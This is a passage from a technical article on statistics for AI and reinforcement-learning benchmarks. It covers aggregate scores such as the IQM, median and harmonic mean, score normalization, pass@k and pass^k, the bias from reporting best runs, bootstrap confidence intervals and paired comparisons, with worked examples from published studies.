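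The IQM is also a poor choice for pass/fail tasks. If an agent succeeds in 80% of all runs, dropping the top and bottom quarters removes every failure and leaves an IQM of 100%. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time gets the same score. Any success rate of 25% or less gives an IQM of 0%.

### Why the median of task means is biased

With few runs, the median of task means can be a biased estimate of the true median. Suppose each run of agent A has a 75% chance of scoring 0.2 and a 25% chance of scoring 2.0. Its true average is 0.65 on every task, so the true median is also 0.65. If an evaluator runs it once on each of three tasks, the middle score is 2.0 only when at least two runs score 2.0, which happens 16% of the time. Otherwise it is 0.2. Over many repetitions, the sample median averages 0.48.

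The bias is upward instead if the agent usually scores 2.0 and occasionally drops to 0.2. The true median is then 1.55, but the sample median averages 1.72. The mean has no such bias, because errors in the task means cancel on average when the evaluator adds them up, though generally not when the evaluator picks the middle one.

More runs make the task means more accurate, which reduces the median's bias, so the medians of two algorithms with different numbers of runs aren't strictly comparable. In the data of Agarwal and colleagues, both the size and the direction of the bias depended on the algorithm. For one algorithm on Atari 100k, a version of the Atari benchmark with little training, the expected median differed by 0.05 points between three runs and 100 runs, while the expected interquartile mean differed by only 0.006.

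The median also leaves out most of the scores in the grid. An agent could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median, but its IQM would fall sharply.

### How the order of Atari algorithms changed

Agarwal and colleagues compared eight algorithms on 55 Atari games after 200 million frames of training (Atari 200M). They scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Most algorithms had five training runs per game, but M-IQN had three and DreamerV2 had eleven. The algorithms' ranking depended on the summary measure and differed even between the median and the interquartile mean (IQM).

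The mean depended heavily on a few games. DreamerV2 and M-IQN both scored above 50 on the game James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean over 55 games, while an agent that played every game at human level would have a mean of 1.

The optimality gap ranked the algorithms differently from the IQM and the median because it counts any score above human level as human level. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that newer algorithms had generally improved relative to humans but seemed to have gotten worse on the games where they were still below human level.

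The performance profiles show the scores at which the ranking of two algorithms changes. More of Rainbow's runs than IQN's exceeded any given score up to about twice human level, and more of IQN's exceeded any higher score. A researcher who wants competent play on as many games as possible would choose Rainbow, while one who wants very high scores would choose IQN. The curves of DreamerV2 and M-IQN crossed several times, and the intervals for DreamerV2's overall scores were wide, so some of the changes in ranking could be due to chance.

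### The runs that the IQM drops

The main objection to the IQM is that it leaves out the worst quarter of the runs, which may be the runs a user most needs to know about. Patterson and colleagues saw rare but catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, some trained agents flew away from the landing site and collected huge penalties until the episode ended. In Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff every time.

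If an algorithm scores 1 in 80% of its runs and −10 in the other 20%, its IQM is 1 but its mean is −1.2. Patterson and colleagues warn against choosing the IQM just because it needs fewer runs.

Agarwal and colleagues propose the IQM together with measures that do include these failures. In the example, the performance profile is at 80% instead of 100% for every score between −10 and 1, and the optimality gap is 2.2 instead of zero. Of the two, only the profile shows whether a fifth of the runs failed badly or all of them fell moderately short. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the mean of the lowest quarter of runs. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) uses a similar measure from finance, *conditional value at risk*, which averages a chosen percentage of the runs, starting from the worst.

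If the evaluator pools scores from all tasks, the lowest quarter may come mostly from hard tasks, on which every run scores badly. To find out whether an algorithm is unreliable, the evaluator should look at the worst runs within each task.

Dropping extreme scores makes more sense across a varied set of tasks than across seeds on one task. Patterson and colleagues point out that some Atari games, such as Pong, are nearly trivial, while others, such as Montezuma's Revenge, are nearly impossible without prior knowledge. Leaving out both kinds gives a better comparison on the games that distinguish the algorithms. On a single task, the dropped runs are failures or successes that a user could get.

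### Putting tasks on a common scale

Scores from different tasks need a common scale before an average means much. The usual method is linear:

normalized score = (score − low reference) ÷ (high reference − low reference)

The reference scores used for normalization can determine which agent ranks higher. Suppose random play scores 0 in two games, and an average human scores 100 in one and 10 in the other. Relative to the human scores, an agent that scores 100 and 20 gets normalized scores of 1.0 and 2.0, for a mean of 1.5. A rival that scores 200 and 12 gets 2.0 and 1.2, for a mean of 1.6. If the high references are instead the record scores, 1,000 and 20, the first agent's mean is 0.55 and the rival's is 0.40.

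Dividing by a weak reference score can also let a few tasks dominate the mean. Papers on Procgen, a set of 16 game-like tasks, often divided each score by the PPO algorithm's score. Agarwal and colleagues found that this produced a few very high values, so the mean depended mostly on a few tasks. They recommend scaling by the estimated lowest and highest possible scores instead.

For quantities that vary by large factors, such as running time, a logarithmic scale may work better. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared several scales on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. On one problem, scores spanned four orders of magnitude. The top 5% of tasks accounted for 79% of the total score on a linear scale, but only 11% on a logarithmic scale.

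Dong and colleagues also grouped the models into *tiers*, sets of systems that a benchmark can't distinguish, keeping the chance of any false split at 5%. Among models released in 2026, the linear scale put the top ten in one tier. The logarithmic scale put them in three, as did a version that caps each task at three times the credit for matching the reference. The cap limits the influence of tasks where the reference is barely better than the starting point. In one coding task, the expert's reference program was only 1.001 times as fast as the starting program, and without a cap that task would account for a third of the total score.

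Ranking methods avoid reference scores, but a model's result then depends on which other models are in the list. When Dong and colleagues scored models by their percentile on each task, adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of all pairs of models. Rankings can, however, be harder to rig than averages of raw scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to take first place on a leaderboard of 4,507 models and 24 tasks. The median model would need 13 tasks if the leaderboard used plain means and 22 if it used the mean win rate, the average share of rivals that a model beats on each task.

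### When a few failed tasks decide the score

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 498 slow workloads from Python libraries such as NumPy and pandas. The agent has to speed up the library's code without breaking its tests. Its score on a task is its speedup divided by that of the human expert who originally improved the code. If the expert made the program 5 times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the agent scores 0.24. An agent that breaks the tests counts as having produced no speedup, so it scores 1 divided by the expert's speedup, with a minimum of 0.001.

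Ma and colleagues combine the tasks with a *harmonic mean*, the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score. This is a common way to average speeds, but it gives very low scores a lot of weight. An agent that fails on the task with the expert's largest speedup, about 249,000-fold, gets the minimum score of 0.001, which adds 1,000 to the sum. Even if the agent matched the expert on the other 497 tasks, its overall score would be 498/1,497, or 0.33 instead of 1. The minimum is meant to stop near-zero scores from dominating, but 0.001 is too low to do that.

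This probably explains why GPT-5.2 scored lower overall than Claude 4.5 Opus in the published ranking (0.148 versus 0.225), even though it beat the expert on more tasks (52% versus 43%).

Dong and colleagues rescored the released runs of seven models. The official harmonic mean put all seven in one tier. A pass-or-fail score for matching the expert separated them into four tiers, partial credit capped at the expert's level gave five, and their capped logarithmic score gave four. The official score used all 498 tasks, while the other scores left out 68 on which the expert's speedup was below 1.2. Leaving out those tasks is unlikely to explain the difference in tiers, because failing one of them lowers the harmonic mean only slightly.

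A score that sorts models into more tiers isn't necessarily better, since it may separate them by something users don't care about. But when a few failures can hide large differences on all the other tasks, a tie under the official score is weak evidence that the models are equally good.

Ma and colleagues write that the scores vary by less than 0.5% between independent runs, and that differences in the ranking therefore reflect real gaps in ability. But the 0.5% covers only repeated timing of finished code. Each agent attempted each task once, so its score could change a lot if it tried again and broke the tests on different tasks.

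The kind of mean matters much less when no score is close to zero and models that do well in one category also do well in the others. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how language models handle long texts, combines three category scores with a harmonic mean. Switching to an arithmetic or geometric mean left the ranking of its 26 models almost unchanged, with no model moving more than three places.

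### The mean run and the median run

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to speed up 32 scientific programs. The reward for a correct program is the share of running time that the agent saves, so a program that is twice as fast earns 50%. A program that is incorrect or no faster earns zero. In version 1.0, eight agents each ran three times on every task. Liu and colleagues took each agent's median reward on each task and averaged those 32 medians to get its official score. They also published the averages of all three runs.

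| Agent | Mean of three runs (%) | Place | Median-reward run (%) | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4-Preview | 35.8 | 1 | 36.5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29.7 | 2 | 29.9 | 2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 | 3 | 26.2 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.6 | 4 | 27.3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.7 | 5 | 19.1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.3 | 6 | 20.6 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.8 | 7 | 19.9 | 6 |
| Hy3 | 11.8 | 8 | 9.8 | 8 |

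Five of the eight agents change places when the median replaces the mean. If an agent earns 90%, 0% and 0% in three runs of a task, its mean reward is 30% but its median is zero. If it earns 90%, 90% and 0%, its mean is 60% and its median is 90%. The median therefore benefits agents that usually succeed on a task, and occasional successes don't raise it.

The median-reward score doesn't describe a typical pass through the benchmark either. Hy3 scored 11.2%, 12.1% and 12.2% in its three passes, all higher than its official 9.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's official score is also below all three of its passes. Both agents probably had many tasks on which one run did much better than the other two, and taking each task's median removed those better runs.

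The order of agents with similar scores is uncertain in both columns. The standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points, and the mean scores of Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash differ by only 0.6 points. The evaluator should still choose the summary before seeing the results, so that no one can pick the column that favors a preferred agent.

Which model ranks first can also depend on how a benchmark rewards large speedups. In version 1.1, with one run per task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved 67.4% of running time on average and Claude Opus 5.5 saved 59.4%. But Opus had the higher *geometric mean* speedup (the 32nd root of the product of the 32 speedups), at 3.94 against 3.83. Going from 10 times to 100 times as fast raises the time saved only from 90% to 99%, whereas every tenfold gain on a task raises the geometric mean by the same factor. Opus achieved at least a tenfold speedup on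 five tasks, and Sonnet did so on four.

The gap in time saved between Opus and Sonnet depends partly on the rule for scoring interrupted runs. The provider's safety system stopped three of Opus's runs, and Liu and colleagues counted them as failures. On the other 29 tasks, Opus saved 65.6%, still less than Sonnet's average over all 32.

### At least one success, or success every time

Two measures summarize an agent's results over several attempts at a pass-or-fail task. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. The two are equal when k is 1. pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and use tests to find one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a company needs an agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

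Suppose one agent solves every task 70% of the time, while another always solves the same 60% of the tasks and never the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Variable agent, pass@k | Variable agent, pass^k | Consistent agent, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 91% | 49% | 60% |
| 3 | 97% | 34% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 17% | 60% |

The variable agent scores higher on pass@k for every k, including a single attempt, but the consistent agent scores higher on pass^k when k is two or more.

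Which system leads can also depend on the k in pass@k. In an example from *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), one system solves three problems with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another solves them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first system's pass@1 is 53% and the second's is 13%. As the number of attempts grows, the second system eventually solves all three problems, while the first still almost never solves the hardest one. The paper puts the crossover at roughly 20 attempts, but the second system is already ahead at 11.

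To estimate either measure, the evaluator runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes c. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For each task, pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success, and pass^k is the share that contain only successes. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. For example, a task with three successes in five runs has ten possible pairs of runs. One pair contains two failures and three pairs contain two successes, so pass@2 is 0.9 and pass^2 is 0.3.

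Putthe observed success rate into the formulas for a known probability consistently underestimates pass@k, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows, and overestimates pass^k. Both errors arise because this method amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so it can count the same run twice. For the observed rate of 0.6, it gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for pass@2 and 0.6² = 0.36 for pass^2.

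*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows with 20 runs on each of 507 tasks, uses the shortcut for pass^k because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, even if the agent sometimes succeeds. This isn't a good reason when the goal is an average over tasks, because estimates that are too high on other tasks balance the zeros and leave the average unbiased.

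The bias is worst when k is close to n. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, its true pass^5 is 33%, but with five runs the shortcut gives 48% on average.

Evaluators should also calculate measures such as pass^k and pass@k for each task before averaging, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of coding tasks per attempt. Raising that overall rate to the fifth power gives a pass^5 of 0.5%, but the actual figure was 15.5%. The corresponding estimate for pass@5 is 88%, but the actual figure was 52.9%. The estimates are wrong because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that such differences can only raise pass^k above the estimate from the overall rate. It suggests checking the size of this gap before treating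 repeated runs as independent trials with the same chance of success.

*BC-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on business software, runs each task five times and reports the mean success rate and pass^5. It leaves out pass@k because its intended users wouldn't keep retrying until something worked. Five runs give only one group of five per task, so pass^5 is the share of tasks that the agent solved every time. This estimate is about as noisy as a single pass through the tasks by an agent whose success rate equals that share. With the same five runs, pass^2 would give a steadier estimate because it uses ten pairs per task.

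### Reporting the best run

If a researcher runs an agent several times and reports only the best score, the result is too high on average. For scores that follow a bell curve, the best score exceeds the true mean by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three runs, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, typical of the coding experiment, reporting the best of five passes would overstate an agent's score by about 1.7 points on average. The agent would then appear better than an equally good one whose mean score was reported.

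More runs make this bias larger, so a team can raise its published score just by running the evaluation more times. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out that taking the highest score over several prompts puts even a model that is only guessing above chance.

Choosing the best run separately for each task inflates the score much more than choosing the best complete pass. In a complete pass, good luck on some tasks partly cancels bad luck on others, but choosing task by task keeps only the good luck. For pass-or-fail tasks, taking the best of five runs on each task gives pass@5, which for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym was 18.5 points above its average. It is legitimate to report this score as pass@5, but not as the agent's ordinary success rate.

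A similar error can occur within one training run. The published scores for CURL, a method for learning Atari games from little experience, were the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older method the same way, its scores were far higher than CURL's.

Some researchers defend reporting the best of several runs by arguing that a user could also run the system several times and keep the best result. Agarwal and colleagues answer that the system being tested is then the whole procedure of making five runs and choosing one. Five runs give only one observation of that procedure, so measuring it requires several sets of five. The user also needs a way to recognize the best result without seeing the benchmark's answers.

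A developer who trains five models and wants to release the best one can choose it on one set of tasks and then test it on new ones. The new score is a fair estimate for that model because it doesn't include the luck that helped the model get selected. It is still too high as an estimate of what the training method usually produces. That estimate requires the average score of all five models.

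## Calculating and reporting a confidence interval

After combining the runs into one score, the evaluator must estimate how far that score might be from the target quantity. For a plain mean of five runs, a simple formula gives an interval of 2.78 standard errors on either side. An interquartile mean over 26 games has no such formula, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws at random from the scores already collected and works for almost any way of combining them.

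### The stratified bootstrap

The software library that they released, rliable, uses a *stratified* bootstrap, which draws separately within each task:

1. For each task, draw as many scores as it had runs, at random and with replacement, from that task's own runs. Some runs will come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Combine the drawn scores in the same way as the original ones, for example with a mean or an IQM.
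3. Repeat the first two steps thousands of times. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions for overall scores and 2,000 for performance profiles.
4. Sort the results. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th.

Suppose an agent scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on one task and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 on another, for an overall mean of 0.6. One repetition might draw 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 from the first task and 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6 from the second, for a mean of 0.65. The spread of thousands of such means approximates the spread that new runs would produce. More repetitions make the percentiles more stable but add no information about the agent.

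### Drawing runs or drawing tasks

The stratified bootstrap keeps the list of tasks fixed, so its interval applies only to a repeat of the evaluation on the same tasks. The method also needs several runs per task, because with only one, every resample contains the same scores and the interval has zero width.

For a claim about new tasks of the same kind, the evaluator should draw whole tasks with replacement and keep all the runs of each drawn task together. This is called a *cluster bootstrap*, and each task's runs form one cluster. The table shows the results of both methods for the earlier example of an agent that always solves 30% of tasks, never solves another 30% and has an even chance of solving each of the rest, with 100 tasks and five runs per task.

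| Unit drawn | Standard error (points) | Correct value | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within each task | 1.3 | 1.4 | The same 100 tasks |
| Whole tasks with their runs | 4.1 | 4.1 | New tasks of the same kind |
| Any of the 500 attempts | 2.2 | none | Neither |

Resampling tasks and then resampling runs within each task makes the interval slightly too wide, because the task averages already include the variation between runs. In the example, this would raise the standard error from 4.1 to 4.3 points.

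Agarwal and colleagues also resampled tasks when they compared algorithms on 55 Atari games. This made the intervals much wider, because some games are far harder than others. It also let them include MuZero, which had only one published run per game.

### When tasks come in groups

Even whole tasks may be too small a unit to resample if several come from the same code repository or author, because an agent that fails one may be more likely to fail the others. The evaluator should resample whole repositories or authors instead, or calculate a *clustered standard error*. For a mean, the evaluator subtracts the overall mean from each task's score, adds up these differences within each group, squares the group totals and adds the squares, then takes the square root of that sum and divides it by the number of tasks. When tasks in a group tend to succeed or fail together, their differences tend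 to have the same sign, which makes the group totals and the standard error larger.

For example, suppose 100 tasks come from 20 repositories, five from each, and results within a repository have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the mean is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times what it would be for unrelated tasks, so a standard error of 5.0 points becomes 6.7. With few groups, the clustered standard error is itself a rough estimate, and the interval needs a multiplier larger than 1.96. For the coding tasks of Vrdoljak and colleagues, grouped by the 17 engineers who wrote them, the multiplier would be about 2.12.

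*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) gives a good example of drawing tasks. The researchers trained a coding model with reinforcement learning while a second model revised its scaffold. They evaluated each trained system three times on 1,442 tasks from three benchmarks and averaged each task's results. Following a method they credit to Miller, they drew tasks with replacement, using the same draws for both systems being compared. The full method beat ordinary training by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from 7.0 to 10.7.

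They trained each system only once, and they state that the intervals don't cover variation from retraining. If the standard deviation between training seeds were about 5 points, as in Verma's experiments, that variation alone would give the difference between two single training runs a standard deviation of about 7 points. A gain of 8.9 points would then be only weak evidence that the method is better. The spread may well be smaller here. The interval is still sound for someone who wants to use one of these trained models.

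### Why the bootstrap fails with three runs

With very few runs, bootstrap intervals are too narrow. On a single task with three runs, a bootstrap resample draws the lowest score all three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. That is more than 2.5%, so the 2.5th percentile is the lowest score, and by the same reasoning the 97.5th is the highest. The "95% interval" therefore runs from the lowest score to the highest. If the scores are symmetric around their true mean, all three fall on the same side of it one time in four, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

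The bootstrap interval is too narrow for two reasons. First, the bootstrap treats the N observed runs as the whole population, so it effectively divides by N instead of N − 1 when estimating the variance. This shrinks the standard error by a factor of √((N − 1)/N), which is 0.82 for three runs. Second, the bootstrap does not account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from a few runs. The standard method for small samples accounts for this with a multiplier from the *t distribution*, which has wider tails than a normal distribution, while the bootstrap percentiles correspond to a multiplier of about 1.96.

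| Runs | Shrinkage of standard error | Multiplier from the t distribution | Bootstrap width relative to t interval | Approximate coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 4.30 | 37% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 2.78 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.26 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.97 | 2.09 | 91% | 93% |

The table is for one task with normally distributed scores. Combining many tasks largely removes the second error, because 26 tasks with three runs each give a fairly good estimate of the overall spread. It does not reduce the shrinkage, because the bootstrap still resamples only three runs per task. For a mean over many tasks, coverage should be about 89% with three runs per task, 92% with five and 94% with ten.

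If the overall score is a plain mean, the evaluator can avoid the shrinkage by calculating the standard error with a formula. The evaluator calculates the variance of the runs on each task, dividing by N − 1, then adds up these variances over the M tasks, divides the sum by N, takes the square root and divides by M. For an IQM, Agarwal and colleagues suggest using a higher nominal level when there are three runs. For a mean of three runs, a nominal level of about 98.5% would give roughly 95% coverage.

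### How many runs the coverage studies called for

To measure coverage, Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm, a version of Rainbow designed to learn from little play, 200 times on each of the 26 games of Atari 100k. For each number of runs, they drew 10,000 sets from the 200, calculated an interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the score from all 200 runs. Ten runs per game were enough for good coverage of the median and the IQM, while three gave intervals that were too narrow. In their appendix, they say that overall scores need five to ten runs. These results are close to what we would expect from the shrinkage alone.

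Confidence intervals for the mean score on a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games their coverage was below 95% even with 30. Scores on most games were skewed or had extreme values, and averaging over 26 games partly evens these out. The researchers also compared four versions of the bootstrap. The simple percentile version used in the procedure above had the best coverage for its width. It did better than a more elaborate version that corrects for bias and skew, even though that version has better theoretical properties in large samples.

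Good coverage doesn't make an interval narrow. For the median on Atari 100k, there was still substantial uncertainty with 50 runs.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They tested eight standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on 14 small classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart and finding a way through a grid. They ran each algorithm about 334,000 times on each problem and treated the results as its true performance. Then they simulated 1,000 evaluations at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and checked how often the bootstrap intervals failed. When all problems counted equally, the intervals were unreliable at 25 seeds. The paper is inconsistent about when they became reliable, giving 50 seeds in one place and more than 100 in another. They advise against relying on the bootstrap with fewer than 100 seeds.

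Agarwal and colleagues checked one interval for one algorithm. Jordan and colleagues set a harder test, counting an evaluation as a success only if the intervals for all eight algorithms were right. To allow for this, they divided the 5% error rate by 112, the number of algorithms times the number of problems, which leaves 0.045% for each interval. With 10,000 bootstrap repetitions, each limit then depends on the two or so most extreme results.

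A few runs provide very little information about such extremes. For one task with ten runs and bell-shaped scores, a bootstrap interval with a nominal error rate of 5% is wrong about 10% of the time, twice as often as it should be. With a nominal rate of 0.045%, it is wrong about 0.9% of the time, which is 20 times the nominal rate.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the same calculation for 25 runs gives a combined failure rate of at most about 2% for the eight intervals, well under the 5% limit, and the real intervals failed more often than that. How Jordan and colleagues scaled scores probably accounts for much of the rest. Agarwal and colleagues scaled Atari scores using fixed scores for random and human play. Jordan and colleagues divided each algorithm's score by the average score of another algorithm, using all eight in turn, and estimated those averages from the same few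 seeds. Suppose a weak algorithm's true average is 10 points above the minimum and a rival scores 50 points above it, so the rival's relative score is 5. If the seeds put the weak algorithm's average at 7 instead, the rival's relative score rises to 7.1. Ratios like this have skewed errors, which the percentile bootstrap handles badly. The problems and algorithms also differed from those in the Atari study, and neither study separated the effects of these differences.

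Jordan and colleagues also tried *adversarial* weights, which they chose so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weighting favored it. These weights, applied to both the problems and the reference algorithms, gave valid intervals with ten seeds, but only because the intervals were very wide. Even with 100 seeds, the average width was about 0.18 on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Intervals based on the t distribution were wider still. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more. The researchers conclude that benchmark scores shouldn't be the only evidence for a new algorithm, and they recommend adding small experiments that test how it works.

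About ten runs per task therefore seem enough for a percentile bootstrap interval on one system's overall score, if the score is on a fixed scale. They aren't enough when a claim requires many intervals to hold at once, or when scores are divided by another system's noisy average.

### Intervals for pass-or-fail results

Many agent benchmarks run each task once and record only a pass or a fail. If the tasks are independent draws from a larger population, the number of passes out of n follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Four methods are common:

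- The *normal* interval is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).
- The *Wilson* interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the true rate being tested.
- The *exact* or Clopper–Pearson interval excludes a true rate only if it would produce a result as high as the observed one, or as low, less than 2.5% of the time.
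- The *Bayesian* interval starts from a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each true rate was before the test, updates it with the results and keeps the middle 95%. The figures below use a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 71.4–108.6% | 59.6–98.2% | 55.5–99.7% | 58.7–97.7% |
| 25 of 50 | 36.1–63.9% | 36.6–63.4% | 35.5–64.5% | 36.6–63.4% |
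| 48 of 50 | 90.6–101.4% | 86.5–98.9% | 86.3–99.5% | 86.5–98.8% |
| 480 of 500 | 94.3–97.7% | 93.9–97.4% | 93.9–97.5% | 93.9–97.4% |

The choice of interval method hardly matters for 25 passes out of 50 or for 500 tasks. When the pass rate is near 100% on a small benchmark, the normal interval includes impossible rates above 100%, and its lower limit is too high. When the pass rate is near 0%, the interval includes negative rates, and its upper limit is too low.

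The binomial distribution gives the coverage of each method. If an agent's true success rate is 96% and the benchmark has 50 tasks, the normal interval contains the true rate in only 87% of repetitions of the evaluation. Nearly all the misses occur when the agent passes every task, which happens in 13% of repetitions and gives a normal interval of zero width. For the same success rate and number of tasks, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals have 95% coverage and the exact interval has 99%.

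The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, but it is usually wider than necessary. Jordan and colleagues used it to show the uncertainty in their own estimates of coverage. The coverage of Wilson and Bayesian intervals can be above or below 95%, depending on the true rate. A Wilson interval is a good default for a small benchmark, and the exact interval is a better choice when too narrow a range would cause serious problems. The Bayesian interval is useful when there is good earlier evidence to put into the prior, but the evaluator then has to state the prior.

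All four methods require independent results, so they don't suit evaluations that run each task several times. In that case, the evaluator should average the runs of each task and resample tasks rather than individual runs.

### What papers report

Most benchmark papers give no measure of uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from research on machine learning and language processing and found that researchers rarely used statistical tests. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, the 445 were selected from 46,114 articles published at six major venues between 2018 and 2024, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The survey points out that differences reported without these checks may still be real. The review is weak evidence about current agent evaluations because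 it ends in 2024 and may miss benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Papers that show uncertainty often show the spread of individual runs. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, studied language models given their earlier attempts at a task and the reward for each. In one experiment, they replaced the true rewards with random ones and plotted the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. They write that random rewards match true ones "within seed variance" on every benchmark. But with three seeds per condition, a 95% interval for the difference between two means extends about 2.3 standard deviations either way, so two curves could lie close together even if the true difference were larger than the plotted spread. Kwon and colleagues have other evidence that rewards matter little, including tests on six models, but an interval for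 the difference would have shown how large an effect this experiment could rule out.

A confidence interval can also be mislabeled. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) introduced SimbaV2, a network design for robot control, and reported a "95% bootstrap confidence interval" for each task. Its appendix gives the formula as the mean plus or minus 1.96 × σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation across the n seeds. This is the normal approximation, which involves no bootstrap resampling.

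One of their results shows the error clearly. In a task where a simulated hand turns a key, one version of SimbaV2 had a success rate of 80.0% over five seeds, with an interval from 40.8% to 119.2%. The only five success rates that fit those numbers are four of 100% and one of 0%. A percentile bootstrap interval for these scores would run from 40% to 100%, and it could not go higher because the bootstrap only averages scores that occurred. The five scores are more informative than either interval because they show that four training runs succeeded completely and one failed completely.

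Lee and colleagues calculated their overall intervals differently, from "all n × T raw samples", meaning every seed on every task. For the ten tasks with the simulated hand, the same version of SimbaV2 averaged 79.4%, with an interval from 68.6% to 88.8%. The asymmetric limits suggest real resampling this time, but the width matches what one gets by drawing from all 50 scores without regard to task. Judging by the published results for each task, this interval is too wide for a claim about the same ten tasks, which would need a range of about 74% to 85%, and too narrow for a claim about new tasks, which would need at least 19 points either way.

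These mistakes probably don't affect the paper's main result. Over 57 tasks, SimbaV2 scored 0.892 ± 0.032 and the earlier version scored 0.780 ± 0.028. Intervals for the same tasks would most likely be narrower.

### A model results line

For the agent in the worked example, a complete report fits in a few lines:

> The mean success rate was 50.0% over 100 tasks, with five runs per task. The 95% confidence interval is 41.9% to 58.1% for new tasks of the same kind and 47.2% to 52.8% for these tasks. We computed the interval for new tasks with a percentile bootstrap, resampling tasks with all their runs 10,000 times. We tested one trained model in one scaffold, so neither interval covers retraining or a change of scaffold.

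The line has to give the numbers of tasks and runs separately, because "500 attempts" could mean 500 tasks run once each or five tasks run 100 times each. It has to name the method and the unit drawn, since the two intervals differ in width by a factor of almost three. It also has to say what was held fixed, or readers may think the interval applies to the training method or to the model in any scaffold. For a reinforcement-learning result, the number of runs should be the number of separately trained systems, with the number of test episodes for each beside it. If the score is not a plain mean, the line has to name it and give the order in which the evaluator combined runs and tasks.

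The evaluator should also publish the score of every run on every task, as Agarwal and colleagues did, so that a reader who wants to make a different claim can calculate the right interval for it.

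## Comparing systems and checking published rankings

Most readers of a benchmark want to know whether one system is better than another. Separate confidence intervals for the two scores are a poor way to find out. When both systems attempt the same tasks, much of the uncertainty from task choice cancels out of the gap but not out of the two intervals, which can overlap widely even when the gap is well established. The evaluator should calculate one interval for the difference instead:

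1. Before looking at the results, name the two systems, what the comparison should hold for, and the smallest gap that would matter.
2. Run both systems on the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each task, average each system's runs and subtract one average from the other.
4. Average these differences to get the gap, and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of tasks to get its standard error.
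5. Extend the interval about two standard errors to either side of the gap. If it excludes zero, the difference is significant.

This is a *paired test*, and in this form it supports a claim about new tasks of the same kind. If tasks come in groups, such as several from one code repository, the evaluator should cluster or resample the differences by group, as with a single score.

### A seven-point gap on 100 tasks

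Suppose two agents score 50% and 57% on the same 100 tasks, with five runs per task. As in the earlier example, each agent has a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10. Their success rates on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.8, so they mostly find the same tasks hard. The variance of the difference on one task is

2 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.8) + 2 × 0.10/5 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10

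Dividing the variance by 100 tasks and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.2 points. An unpaired test omits the factor (1 − 0.8), which raises the variance to 0.34 and the standard error to 5.8 points.

| Rule for declaring a difference | Smallest gap that passes |
|---|---|
| The two separate 95% intervals do not overlap | 16.2 points |
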